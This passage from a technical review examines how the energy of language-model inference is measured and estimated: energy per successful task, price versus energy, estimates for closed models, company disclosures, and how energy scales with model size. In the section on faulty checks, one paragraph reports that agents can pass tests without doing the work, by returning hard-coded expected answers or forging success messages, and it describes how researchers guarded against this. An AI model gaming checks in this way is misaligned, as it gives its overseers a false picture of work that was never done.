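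When a model never succeeds, *Energy per Successful Goal* recommends reporting its energy per success as undefined, along with a lower bound. The bound is the energy per attempted goal divided by the highest success rate that the data allow at 95% confidence. Granite had no successes in 60 runs, so that rate is about 6%. If the runs were independent, a success would take Granite at least 31 kJ, compared with 1.1 kJ for Qwen3 30B.

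Another proposal comes from Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, who wanted to know how much chat traffic could move from data centres to personal computers. They define

- accuracy per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power
- accuracy per joule = average accuracy ÷ average energy per query

"Intelligence per Watt" measures accuracy per watt. Because power leaves out time, a machine that takes a minute to answer gets the same score as one that takes a second at the same power and accuracy. It reports that the best local setup of 2023 answered 23.2% of queries correctly and the best of 2025 answered 71.3%. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, from 0.00079 to 0.0042, which implies that average power fell from about 293 to 171 watts. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold. This gain is 3.4 times the gain in accuracy per watt, which is roughly how much faster the newer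 setup answered.

Accuracy per watt can help when heat or battery output limits the power a device may draw. For electricity use, the right measure is accuracy per joule. It is the reciprocal of energy per correct answer, so it ranks models in the same order and has the same faults. Accuracy per watt favors weak models even more when they draw little power. A phone that drew 10 watts and answered 20% of questions correctly would score 0.02, nearly five times the best result above. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran one query at a time and counted only the GPU's energy, so their values don't describe a busy server.

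Yang and Armour use a Pareto frontier, which shows score and energy separately. A model that scores poorly but uses little energy can still be on the frontier, but readers can see its low score. The frontier also identifies configurations that are hard to justify, such as a Granite configuration that scored 77.6 and used 27 times as much energy as a Gemma configuration that scored 79.5. It doesn't determine which of the remaining configurations is best.

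A user choosing a model has to decide how often it must be right, because the measurements can't determine that. *Energy per Successful Goal* suggests setting this minimum success rate first, then choosing the model that reaches it with the lowest energy per successful goal. In the example above, a user who needs at least 70% correct would choose the model at 625 J. Replacing energy per attempted goal with energy per successful goal was enough to change the preferred model in 6 of the paper's 14 rankings.

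### When the check is wrong

Counting completed tasks requires checking the outputs, and the checks are sometimes wrong. The same team compared its automatic checks with a person's judgement on 31 outputs, and the results matched on 28. The other three were correct arithmetic answers that the checker rejected because the model had repeated a number from the question after giving the answer.

A check that wrongly rejects a tenth of all correct work raises the measured energy per completed task by 11% for every model, so the ranking stays the same unless some models' style of answering causes more rejections. Wrong acceptances mostly benefit weak models, which give more wrong answers. Suppose a check accepts a tenth of all wrong answers and each attempt uses 1 kJ. A model that is right 20% of the time then appears to be right 28% of the time, and its measured energy per completed task drops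 from 5.0 to 3.6 kJ. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the figure drops only from 1.11 to 1.10 kJ.

Agents can also pass a test without doing the work, for example by writing a program that returns the expected answer for the one input they were given. Abkin and colleagues therefore tested submissions on fresh inputs. Before using a check, they confirmed that it accepted known solutions and rejected constant answers and forged success messages. Much everyday work can't be tested this way. For open-ended chat, Saad-Falcon and colleagues had another language model compare each answer with one from a much larger model, and counted the answer as accurate if it was judged at least as good.

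Abkin and colleagues did not count the energy used by their final check of each task. For most tasks the median was at most 0.13 kJ. For bug fixes with the higher limits, where the check runs the library's own tests, it reached 10 kJ for the 4-bit model, five times the energy of a median attempt in the main experiment. A company that has to run those tests before accepting a fix should include that energy in the total for the task.

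### Money per task and energy per task

Most users never see energy figures, but they do see prices, so it is tempting to use one as a guide to the other. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial services, writes the two side by side:

- energy per correct answer = energy per token × tokens per answer ÷ accuracy
- money per correct answer = price per token × tokens per answer ÷ accuracy

A price list gives only the first term of the second line. The paper estimates the corresponding energy at roughly 0.1–1 watt-hour (360–3,600 J) per output token on an H100. Even the dense 70-billion-parameter model that Yang and Armour ran for a single user on eight H100s needed only 33 J per token, so the range was probably meant to be in joules.

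Price per token is an unreliable guide to total cost. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower list price actually cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a program for sending each request to a suitable model, found only one such reversal. Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower list price than GPT-5-nano but cost 29% more per query. For most models in that test, input made up 58–86% of the cost, so differences in output length had less effect. These differences can matter much more for reasoning models, for which *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the median share of cost that goes to reasoning tokens at 94.7%. *OckBench* (2025) describes how models that look cheap by size or price per token can become expensive through long reasoning that doesn't lead to an answer.

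A falling price per token doesn't guarantee a smaller bill either. According to a press report that *Energy per Successful Goal* cites, Uber's price per token halved in a year while its token use grew by 450%. Together those changes multiply spending by 2.75.

Money per task includes the number of tokens and the failures, so it is closer to energy per task than a list price is. It is still a rough guide, because prices weight the kinds of token differently from energy. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens and the cost of a coding agent at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. The last row applies the energy values that *Long Live the Librarian!* measured for a small model on an A100 to the same mix of tokens:

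| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Share of money | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |
| Estimated share of energy | 5% | 3% | 92% |

The energy row combines one model's traffic with another's measurements, and cached tokens account for a larger share in other estimates. But if output uses most of the energy, halving the cached input would cut the cost by about 13% and save very little energy.

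Electricity is also a small part of a provider's costs. Yang and Armour calculated how much accelerator hardware each of four platforms would need to match the output of one RTX PRO 6000. At second-hand prices, the hardware would cost roughly $24,000–34,000. The accelerators' electricity would cost $500–1,700 a year at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or $2,000–6,800 over four years. The comparison leaves out the host computers, cooling and maintenance.

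Hardware costs more than electricity, so the cost of a task depends mainly on how long it occupies a chip. Energy also depends on that time, so cost and energy often rise and fall together. But chips draw different amounts of power, and slow, low-power machines can use less energy per task and still cost more because the operator has to buy more of them. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the 41 Wh that Couch estimated for a median Claude Code session costs less than a cent, so a buyer who compares only prices gives energy almost no weight.

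## Estimating the energy of services that cannot be metered

Couch had to estimate the energy of those Claude Code sessions because Anthropic doesn't publish it. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has disclosed how its models compare in energy use. An outsider can see the text, the price and the response speed, but has to guess the number of parameters, the chips and the batch size. Researchers have tried four ways to estimate the energy without these details, each depending mainly on a different guess. They all estimate energy per response, which most call energy per query, and none divides it by the number of correct answers.

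### Microsoft's equation

*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, which Felipe Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft published in the journal *Joule*, uses large open models as stand-ins for closed ones. Their speed on known hardware is public. With power in kilowatts and the result in watt-hours,

energy per response = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × node power × output tokens ÷ throughput

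A node is one server, here with eight H100s, and throughput is the number of tokens per second the node generates across all its users. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. The full equation also divides by an efficiency factor, which is 1 for today's systems and larger when modeling the 8- to 20-fold savings the paper projects.

The energy of a 300-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, can be estimated from the node's power and throughput. The node can draw at most 10.2 kW, and at 70% of that it draws 7.14 kW. One benchmark in the paper gives a throughput of 2,050 tokens a second, so the answer takes 0.146 seconds of the node's time and uses 1.04 kJ. With a PUE of 1.2, that comes to 0.35 Wh. A second benchmark for this model in the same table, with the same number format, number of GPUs and text lengths, gives 3,662 tokens a second, which lowers the estimate to 0.19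 Wh. The choice of benchmark changes the result by a factor of 1.8, even for a model whose size is public.

Real services vary in all these inputs, so the team drew 10,000 random combinations for each model:

| Input | Values sampled |
|---|---|
| Node power | Centred on 70% of the maximum; 90% of draws between 40% and 90% |
| PUE | 90% of draws between 1.05 and 1.40 |
| Output tokens, ordinary query | Median 300, middle half 129–618 |
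| Output tokens, long query | Median 5,000, middle half 2,040–9,717 |
| Input tokens | Fixed at 500 |
| Throughput | Calculated for each length from published benchmarks |

*Energy Use of AI Inference*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, gives a median of 0.31 Wh per ordinary query for three models above 200 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra 253B), with the middle half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For long queries, the median is 3.91 Wh. An earlier version of the study gave a median of 0.34 Wh for ordinary queries.

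Most of the spread from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh comes from differences in answer length, not uncertainty about the median, so a company's figure that falls within it does little to confirm the estimate. A better test is to compare the estimate for one open model with a measurement. For Llama 3.1 405B, the equation gives a median of 0.39 Wh, while the ML.ENERGY Benchmark measured 0.21 Wh at the GPUs. Multiplying that measurement by Google's factor of about 1.7 to account for the rest of the facility gives 0.36 Wh, which is close to the estimate.

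The long-query figure is less secure. Oviedo and colleagues hold throughput constant for answers beyond the benchmarked lengths, although it already falls within the benchmarks. With short prompts, Llama 3.1 405B drops from 4,572 tokens a second to 2,911 when its answers lengthen from 2,048 tokens to 4,096. They acknowledge that this probably makes their estimate too low. They check it against a measurement of DeepSeek-R1, which used 7.45 Wh per response on B200 GPUs, and multiply that by 2.8 to get 20.9 Wh for H100s. But 2.8 is the B200's advantage in speed, and the B200 also draws more power. Chung and colleagues' median energy saving of 35% implies a factor of about 1.5, which would make the H100 figure roughly 11 Wh.

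The estimates for single models are also weaker evidence about the effect of size than they seem. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, less than a tenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, yet its estimate is higher, at 0.63 Wh. This is because its benchmarked throughput was low, at 1,300 tokens a second on ten GPUs, which may reflect early serving software more than the model itself.

### Counting arithmetic operations

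Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) starts from the arithmetic instead. Epoch AI, a research group, made this estimate for GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Generating a token takes about two operations for every active parameter. The calculation then runs as follows:

- GPT-4o has perhaps 100 billion active parameters, so a 500-token answer takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ operations.
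- An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a 16-bit format, so at full speed the answer needs 0.1 seconds of one GPU's time.
- In practice the GPU achieves about 10% of that speed, which makes it one second.
- With its share of the server and building, an H100 accounts for up to 1,500 watts, and about 70% of that on average, or 1,050 watts.

One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 J, or 0.29 Wh.

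The parameter count is a guess, but the assumed 10% compute utilization matters more. Memory bandwidth usually limits decoding, so that one percentage has to account for the effects of batch size and KV cache length. At 5% the estimate would be 0.58 Wh per answer, and at 20% it would be 0.15 Wh.

Epoch AI checks its assumption of 10% utilisation against prices. At full 8-bit speed, the GPU time for a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B would cost about 22 cents, but providers charged $3.50 on average, or 16 times as much. If they make no profit, their GPUs run at about 6% of full 8-bit speed. This equals about 13% of the 16-bit speed used in the main calculation, which is half as fast. The result supports the assumption reasonably well, though if providers do make a profit, their GPUs work harder than this and use less energy per token. With different assumptions about model size, length and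 utilisation, Epoch AI's estimates range from about 0.1 to 4 Wh. It also estimates about 2.5 Wh for a prompt of 10,000 tokens and 40 Wh for one of 100,000.

The same article explains what was wrong with the widely repeated figure of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query. Alex de Vries derived it in 2023 from another firm's estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs. That estimate assumed 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per query, a model with 175 billion parameters, and servers with older A100 GPUs, which de Vries assumed drew their maximum power. Real chat answers averaged fewer than 300 tokens in a large set of conversations. Epoch AI calculates that reducing the output from 2,000 tokens to 500 and the model from 175 billion parameters to 100 billion cuts the energy sevenfold, and that newer chips account for much of the remaining difference. Three watt-hours is far too high for an ordinary chat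 answer from a busy service, though it is still plausible for a long reasoning answer.

Other high figures come from servers that handled one request at a time. The AI Energy Score measured 1.72 Wh per response for Llama 3.1 70B. Oviedo and colleagues convert this to 1.01 Wh in FP8, compared with their own estimate of 0.09 Wh. Such measurements may be accurate for a nearly idle server, but they estimate that these tests overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20.

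Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate was 0.3 Wh, but it had a narrower boundary, so comparing the two would not show whether chatbots have become less efficient.

### Timing the public interface

Anyone can send a request to a commercial model and time the answer. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, used published timings of this kind to estimate energy for 30 models:

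energy per response = (time to first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × power assigned to one request × PUE

The tokens per second here are what one user sees, whereas Microsoft's equation uses the output of the whole server, so the team has to estimate that user's share of the server's power. It assigns closed flagship models to a class that needs all eight GPUs, assumes that the GPUs draw 45–60% of their maximum power, and divides the total among a batch of eight requests. Each request then gets about a sixteenth of the server's 10.2-kilowatt maximum, or 0.65 kilowatts. If GPT-4o takes two seconds to write 300 tokens, it uses about 0.4 Wh with a PUE of 1.12, close to the paper's average of 0.42 Wh.

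Batch size affects this estimate most. In the paper's test, halving the batch from eight to four would raise the figure to about 0.76 Wh, and doubling it to 16 would lower it to about 0.24 Wh. The authors chose eight because they expect companies to keep batches below 16 to answer quickly. But Chung and colleagues ran models at batch sizes in the hundreds with delays that chat users accept, so eight is probably too low for a popular service.

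Assuming the wrong batch size can distort comparisons between models unless the error is the same factor for every model. It can even reverse them, because a larger batch slows each user's answer while reducing the energy per token. In the invented table used earlier to explain batching, going from 32 requests to 256 raises the time per token from 25 to 60 milliseconds and cuts the energy per token from 0.35 to 0.15 J. Someone who timed both settings and assumed the same batch size for each would conclude that the second used 2.4 times as much energy, when it used less than half as much.

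This ambiguity affects one of the paper's main findings. GPT-4o mini, the smaller model, answered more slowly than GPT-4o, and Jegham and colleagues inferred that OpenAI ran it on older A100 GPUs. They estimate that GPT-4o mini used as much energy as GPT-4o for a short answer and more for a long one. But OpenAI could equally have been running it in very large batches, which would also slow it down but would reduce the energy used per answer.

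The estimates for open models in the same set suggest how large the error may be. The estimate for a short answer is 1.10 Wh with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.25 Wh with Llama 3.3 70B, although both models have 70 billion parameters and the team assumed the same type of server for both. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate is 1.99 Wh, more than nine times the energy that the ML.ENERGY Benchmark measured at the GPUs. The estimate also includes energy used outside the GPUs, but this explains less than a factor of two of the difference.

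### Matching closed models to measured ones

In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group released the newest method, CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). The research and advisory company helps businesses measure the energy and emissions of their AI use. According to *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Saporiti, 2026), its founders are Sasha Luccioni, formerly of the AI company Hugging Face, and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly of Salesforce. The company offers clients energy factors for individual models and plans a data feed for carbon-accounting software, so it gains if businesses adopt its estimates. But it has published its method and data, so others can check them.

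The team first measured more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 test runs. It varied the hardware, the batch size and how the GPUs shared the work. It then matched each closed model to the open models that performed most like it, mainly in speed, and used their measured power to estimate the closed model's energy. Google's Gemini models run on Google's own chips, which outsiders can't meter, so the team started from Google's published figure for accelerator energy instead. Agreement between CLEER's and Google's figures for Gemini therefore doesn't independently confirm either one.

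CLEER improves on timing alone by using real measurements to link speed to energy. The result still depends most on the assumption that models which answer at similar speeds use similar amounts of energy. A fast answer can come from a small model, a small batch or a newer chip, and each affects energy use differently. Testing many configurations shows the range of possibilities, but it can't identify which configuration Anthropic or OpenAI uses.

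In these estimates, the choice of model can change the energy used for the same work more than 30-fold. More capable tiers, such as Anthropic's Opus, use nearly four times as much energy on average as light tiers, such as Haiku. A typical agent session uses 27 times as much as a typical chat session with the same model. In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use.

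Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses the same token count for every model, so it effectively ranks them by energy per token and ignores the energy a model saves by writing shorter answers. Its default PUE is 1.45, a US average. Google's is 1.09, so for a company with data centers like Google's, the default alone would overstate total energy by a third. Saporiti reports that Anthropic's models have the highest estimates, but because of these two choices and the matching by speed, this is weak evidence that they are the least efficient.

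Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News that companies which think the estimates are wrong are welcome to prove it with data of their own.

### What companies have published themselves

OpenAI's figure comes from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which Willison (2025) quotes as saying that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours". The post doesn't define a query or an average, and it doesn't give the length of the answers or the equipment counted. BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the figure covers one model or several, and that OpenAI released GPT-5 to all ChatGPT users two months after the post. It is also unclear whether OpenAI measured or estimated the figure. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI*, a page for teachers and students, cites Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh for ChatGPT's energy use and adds no evidence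 of its own.

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh has a documented method, but it is a median, while OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh is described as an average. In the Microsoft study's simulated queries, the average energy is about 1.8 times the median. If ChatGPT's queries vary as much, their median would be about 0.19 Wh, which is lower than Google's.

The French developer Mistral reports emissions and water use instead of energy. Its *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* reports that a 400-token response from its assistant emits 1.14 grams of CO₂-equivalent and uses 45 millilitres of water, excluding the user's device. The study, by the consultancy Carbone 4, is broader than the other disclosures because it covers the whole life cycle, from making the hardware to training and running the model. The emissions figure can't be converted to watt-hours without knowing the carbon intensity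 of the electricity. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, a value researchers have used for France, the response would take 20 Wh. With gas power at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would take 1.8 Wh. Both results are too high if part of the 1.14 grams comes from making the hardware.

Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (October 2026) puts a typical request to the open model Kimi K3 at 0.4 grams of CO₂ in Sweden and 3.2 grams in Texas, on identical hardware. The request presumably uses the same energy in both places, so the difference would come from how the electricity is generated. Berget AI, a smaller Swedish provider, shows customers the emissions of each request, which is more detail than the large developers offer, but its headline figures are also in grams rather than watt-hours.

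Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, makes the general complaint that these disclosures use different boundaries, workloads and units.

### From one query to a billion

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries a day use 0.73 GWh, equivalent to a constant draw of 30 megawatts. This is more than twice the 0.31 GWh found by multiplying the median of 0.31 Wh by a billion, for two reasons. Total energy depends on the mean energy per query, which long answers raise to about 0.56 Wh. The team also multiplies by 1.31 to cover networking (a factor of 1.10), changes in demand over the day (1.08) and spare machines (1.10).

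If a tenth of the queries are long ones, the total rises to 1.7 GWh a day, or about 70 megawatts. This implies that the average long query uses about 8 Wh, twice the median for long queries, and that long queries use about 60% of the energy. The fleet total depends heavily on how many people use thinking modes, which companies rarely disclose. The estimate also excludes agents' tool calls and long prompts. If one in a hundred of the billion requests were an agent session, at Couch's 41 Wh per session, they would add 0.41 GWh a day.

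Other methods give totals of the same order of magnitude. Jegham and colleagues projected 391–463 GWh for 772 billion GPT-4o queries in 2025, or 0.51–0.60 GWh per billion queries. Altman's average would give 0.34 GWh per billion, though it is unclear whether it includes idle machines.

The Microsoft paper also estimates that 10 billion queries a day would use about 1.2 TWh a year. That total matches its scenario with future efficiency savings, in which a billion queries use 0.33 GWh. At the present-day rate of 0.73 GWh per billion queries, the total would be 2.7 TWh.

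### Large differences and small ones

The estimates for a short chat answer (0.31, 0.29 and 0.42 Wh) differ more than they appear to, because Epoch AI assumes 500 tokens and the other two assume about 300. At 300 tokens, Epoch AI's figure would be 0.18 Wh, so the highest estimate is 2.4 times the lowest. They still show that a short answer from a busy service takes tenths of a watt-hour, which is enough to reject a claim of 3 Wh. A planner who knows the mix of short and long queries could also use them to plan a data centre's electricity to within a factor of a few.

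Ranking two similar services requires much more precision. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a short answer takes 0.42 Wh from GPT-4o and 0.92 Wh from GPT-4.1, a factor of 2.2. Their estimates for two Llama models of equal size differ by a factor of 4.5, so the true order of the two GPT models could easily be the reverse. CLEER's fourfold difference between tiers is more believable because it averages over several models. Its 30-fold difference between the extremes is larger than any of the errors described here. For two services in the same tier, a buyer will learn more by running a sample of their own tasks on both and comparing the number of tokens billed, since none of the four methods fully accounts for that difference.

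## What more parameters do to energy per token

Open models allow a direct test of the first reading of the claim about scale, that a larger model uses less energy per output token, because their sizes are public and researchers can meter the GPUs that run them. For dense models of the same design, energy per token should instead rise roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Measurements mostly match this expectation, except for very small models, models that barely fit in memory, and mixture-of-experts models. Figures are GPU energy per token unless otherwise stated.

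### Why energy per token should follow size

To produce one token, a dense model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two arithmetic operations per parameter. The chip also fetches every parameter from memory at each decode step, and the requests in the batch share that work. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, list the energy of both on an A100: 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation and about 105 picojoules per byte read. With two bytes per parameter, this gives

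energy per token ≈ parameters × (1.4 + 210 ÷ batch size) pJ + KV cache bytes read × 105 pJ

For a single request, fetching the parameters takes 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic. At a batch size of 150 the two are equal. The expression in brackets doesn't depend on the model, so doubling the parameters doubles the first part of the formula at any batch size. Here is the result for two Llama 3.1 models, with 1,000 tokens of text in each request's cache:

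| | 8B | 70B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.0 billion | 70.6 billion | 8.8 |
| Arithmetic | 0.011 J | 0.099 J | 8.8 |
| Reading parameters, batch size 1 | 1.68 J | 14.8 J | 8.8 |
| Reading parameters, batch size 150 | 0.011 J | 0.099 J | 8.8 |
| Reading the KV cache | 0.014 J | 0.034 J | 2.5 |
| Total, batch size 1 | 1.71 J | 14.9 J | 8.7 |
| Total, batch size 150 | 0.036 J | 0.23 J | 6.4 |

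The KV cache grows more slowly than the parameter count as models get larger. Each layer stores the same amount per token in both models, so the 70B, with 80 layers to the 8B's 32, has a cache 2.5 times as large per token. When many requests share the parameters, the cache makes up more of the total, and the larger model's disadvantage shrinks from 8.7 times to 6.4 times. Longer texts would shrink it further.

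The formula underestimates energy per token because it leaves out static power and the traffic between GPUs. Static power still adds energy roughly in proportion to the parameters, since the duration of a decode step grows in that proportion once the chip is busy. The chip also does unnecessary arithmetic, because its matrix units work on blocks of fixed size and a small batch leaves most of each block empty. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 could issue up to 64 times as many operations as Llama 3.1 8B needed, but this padding and the associated data movement took at most about a fifth of the energy above static power.

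Niu, Sencer and colleagues tested a formula with the same two memory terms, one for parameters divided by batch size and one for the cache, plus a third term for time (*The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, 2026). On three models and two generations of Nvidia GPU, its estimates for conditions left out of the fit came within 3.73% of the measured energy. They fitted the constants separately for each model and machine, so the test supports the form of the equation but does not show that energy per byte is the same for models of all sizes.

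### Where the line bends

The cleanest evidence comes from models that researchers altered one feature at a time. *From Prompts to Power* (Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2025) reports more than 32,500 measurements of GPU energy, made with vLLM on 155 model designs. Many of these were real models made deeper, shallower, wider or narrower. The altered models would write nonsense, but their energy use is still informative because the number of tokens was fixed.

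When only the number of layers in Google's Gemma 7B changed, from 14 to 84, energy rose linearly. When only the width changed, versions with widths from 384 to 1,536, or 1.1 to 4.3 billion parameters, used similar amounts of energy on an A100, and only wider ones used clearly more. The GPU has to run the layers in order, and starting each operation takes a few microseconds however small it is, so below a certain width the chip spends much of its time on these delays. This explanation fits the finding that CUDA graphs, which start a whole sequence of operations with one command, saved energy mainly in small models.

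The other bend appears when a model almost fills the GPU memory. Caravaca and colleagues cut Llama 3 70B down to as few as 10 layers and ran each version on two A100s. Energy rose linearly with the number of layers until the full 80, where it jumped. The full model left room for only about 18,000 tokens of KV cache, enough for ten requests with 900 tokens in and 900 out. It used less energy on four A100s than on two, while Gemma 7B used more on four than on one. Scarce memory had the same effect on GPT-OSS 120B on a single H100.

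Changing the chip can therefore change the apparent effect of model size. For conversational tasks limited to 100 milliseconds per token, Chung and colleagues found that moving from H100s to B200s, which have more than twice the memory, cut energy per token by 14% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Qwen3-32B. This reduced the ratio of the larger model's energy per token to the smaller model's by about a quarter.

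*TokenPowerBench* (2025) shows that oversized hardware can make energy per token rise much less steeply with model size. On a server with four H100s, going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3 family raised energy per token by a factor of only 7.3. The paper calls this trend "super-linear", but that would require an increase of more than 70-fold. A 1B model can't keep four H100s busy, so much of the energy attributed to its tokens probably went to unused capacity.

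### Pythia, Qwen and Llama

Later work has superseded the 2023 benchmark by Samsi and colleagues, which ran the first LLaMA models on V100 and A100 GPUs. Researchers have now measured several model families at three or more sizes. Some of the models measured were not instruction-tuned, but tuning doesn't change the number of parameters and should hardly affect energy per token.

The Pythia research models are meant to differ only in size. In *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM*, Pronk and Zhao (2025) ran seven of them, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a computer with two RTX 3090 graphics cards. They sent each model 100 unfinished passages at once and divided the GPU energy by the number of requests. Energy per request rose almost in proportion to model size, except that the 410-million-parameter model used about as much as the 1-billion one.

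The Pythia models' different depths explain the exception. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion one has 16 wider layers, so the smaller model has more steps to run in sequence. In the two pairs with equal numbers of layers (410 million and 1.4 billion with 24, 2.8 and 6.9 billion with 32), the larger model used more energy. Pronk and Zhao measured energy per request and don't report answer lengths, which could account for part of any difference in energy. Their software also read the sensors only every 15 seconds, which is coarse for small models that may finish 100 short requests sooner than that.

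An earlier study by Argerich and Patiño-Martínez measured the same models per token. According to *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), Pythia-1B used less energy per token than Pythia-410M. Pronk and Zhao describe the same result as roughly equal energy use.

Chung and colleagues compared dense Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on science problems. Each model ran on one B200 GPU at its most efficient batch size. Energy per token rose with each increase in size, reaching 0.312 J for the 32-billion-parameter model.

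Caravaca and colleagues provide the longest series for Llama. The table shows each model's most efficient setup with batching. The last two columns assume 300 output tokens per response:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Energy per response | Energy per token | Energy per token and billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 1 L4 | 0.0028 Wh | 0.034 J | 27 mJ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 1 H100 | 0.0047 Wh | 0.056 J | 18 mJ |
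| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.03 billion | 1 H100 | 0.0075 Wh | 0.090 J | 11 mJ |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.6 billion | 4 H100s | 0.0835 Wh | 1.00 J | 14 mJ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 406 billion | 16 H100s | 0.3542 Wh | 4.25 J | 10 mJ |

The last two rows are the source of a comparison that seems to favour larger models. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives them as 0.08 and 0.35 Wh, both for 300 output tokens in a 16-bit format. The larger model is 5.8 times the size of the smaller one and uses about 4.4 times the energy. The rounded figures are consistent with any ratio from 4.1 to 4.7, and the unrounded figures give 4.2.

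Even the unrounded ratio is little evidence of the effect of size alone. From 8B to 70B, energy rises more than proportionally, by a factor of 11 for 8.8 times the parameters. From 70B to 405B it rises less than proportionally, which roughly offsets the first step, so the 405B model uses 47 times the energy of the 8B model with 51 times the parameters. The hardware used for the 405B model is also uncertain. *From Prompts to Power* lists 16 H100s in its table, but the 21.7 Wh it gives there for a single prompt is the same figure that its text reports for a run on 16 A100s.

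The ML.ENERGY Benchmark reports median energy per response of 0.04 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.21 Wh for the 405B, with answers of nearly equal length. Per token, the larger model used about 5.2 times as much energy. But the 405B ran in FP8 and the 70B in BF16, which probably lowered the ratio. In the same format, it could easily be 5.8 or more.

Two other model families in Caravaca and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. On an L4, a small data-centre GPU, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's older OPT model used 3.5 times as much energy as the 125-million version, for 10.5 times the size. On H100s, the 66-billion version used 4.4 times as much energy as the 13-billion version, for 5.1 times the size. Qwen2.5-14B used 2.4 times as much energy as the 7B version on the same H100, for 1.9 times the size. Energy grows slowly with size among the smallest models and close to proportionally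 among the larger ones, though it can grow faster or slower than this depending on the hardware.

### What mixture-of-experts models save

A mixture-of-experts model does arithmetic only with its active parameters, so it should use much less energy per token than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B used about 0.09 J per token on the science problems, 3.56 times less than the dense Qwen3-32B. This reduction is large, but smaller than the roughly tenfold difference in active parameters.

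Some of the saving comes from a smaller KV cache rather than from the experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with four sets of keys and values each, while Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with eight, so the 30B model's cache is 2.7 times smaller per token. This matters a great deal when answers run to thousands of tokens.

The saving falls short of tenfold partly because a batch needs more experts than any one of its tokens does. Pina and De Silva (2026), in *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing*, counted how many of the 128 experts per layer a batch used in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gigabytes in this table follow from their figure of 34.7 GB of expert parameters read per step at a batch size of 64. The last column is the dense 32B model's 64 GB divided by the batch size:

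| Batch size | Experts read per layer | Expert parameters read per token | Dense 32B, parameters read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.6 GB | 64 GB |
| 16 | 49 | 1.4 GB | 4.0 GB |
| 64 | 77 | 0.54 GB | 1.0 GB |

For a single request, the mixture-of-experts model reads about 1/18 as much parameter data as the dense one. At a batch size of 64, it reads a little more than half as much. In batches of several hundred, it would read nearly as much as the dense model but still do less arithmetic.

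These counts are lower than random routing would produce, because the router tends to send tokens to the same experts. But all the text came from Wikipedia articles, and a batch of unrelated requests might use more experts.

Pina and De Silva also tested directly whether the number of experts read affects energy per token when active parameters stay the same. They changed the routing so that requests in a batch shared experts more often, with each token still using eight. On two RTX A6000 cards, this cut the experts read per layer from 77 to 53 at a batch size of 64, and energy per token fell by 18%, from 1.54 to 1.27 J. At a batch size of 16, it fell by 12%. The model's output changed slightly, but any loss on two short benchmarks was too small to detect.

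Total parameters also determine how many GPUs a model needs. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B-A22B used more energy per token than the dense 32B, even though it has fewer active parameters. They attribute this to the number of GPUs, since it needed eight B200s and the 32B needed one. An FP8 version on four B200s used less energy, about 0.4 J per token, but still more than the 32B's 0.312 J. Running a dense model with 235 billion parameters would take far more energy.

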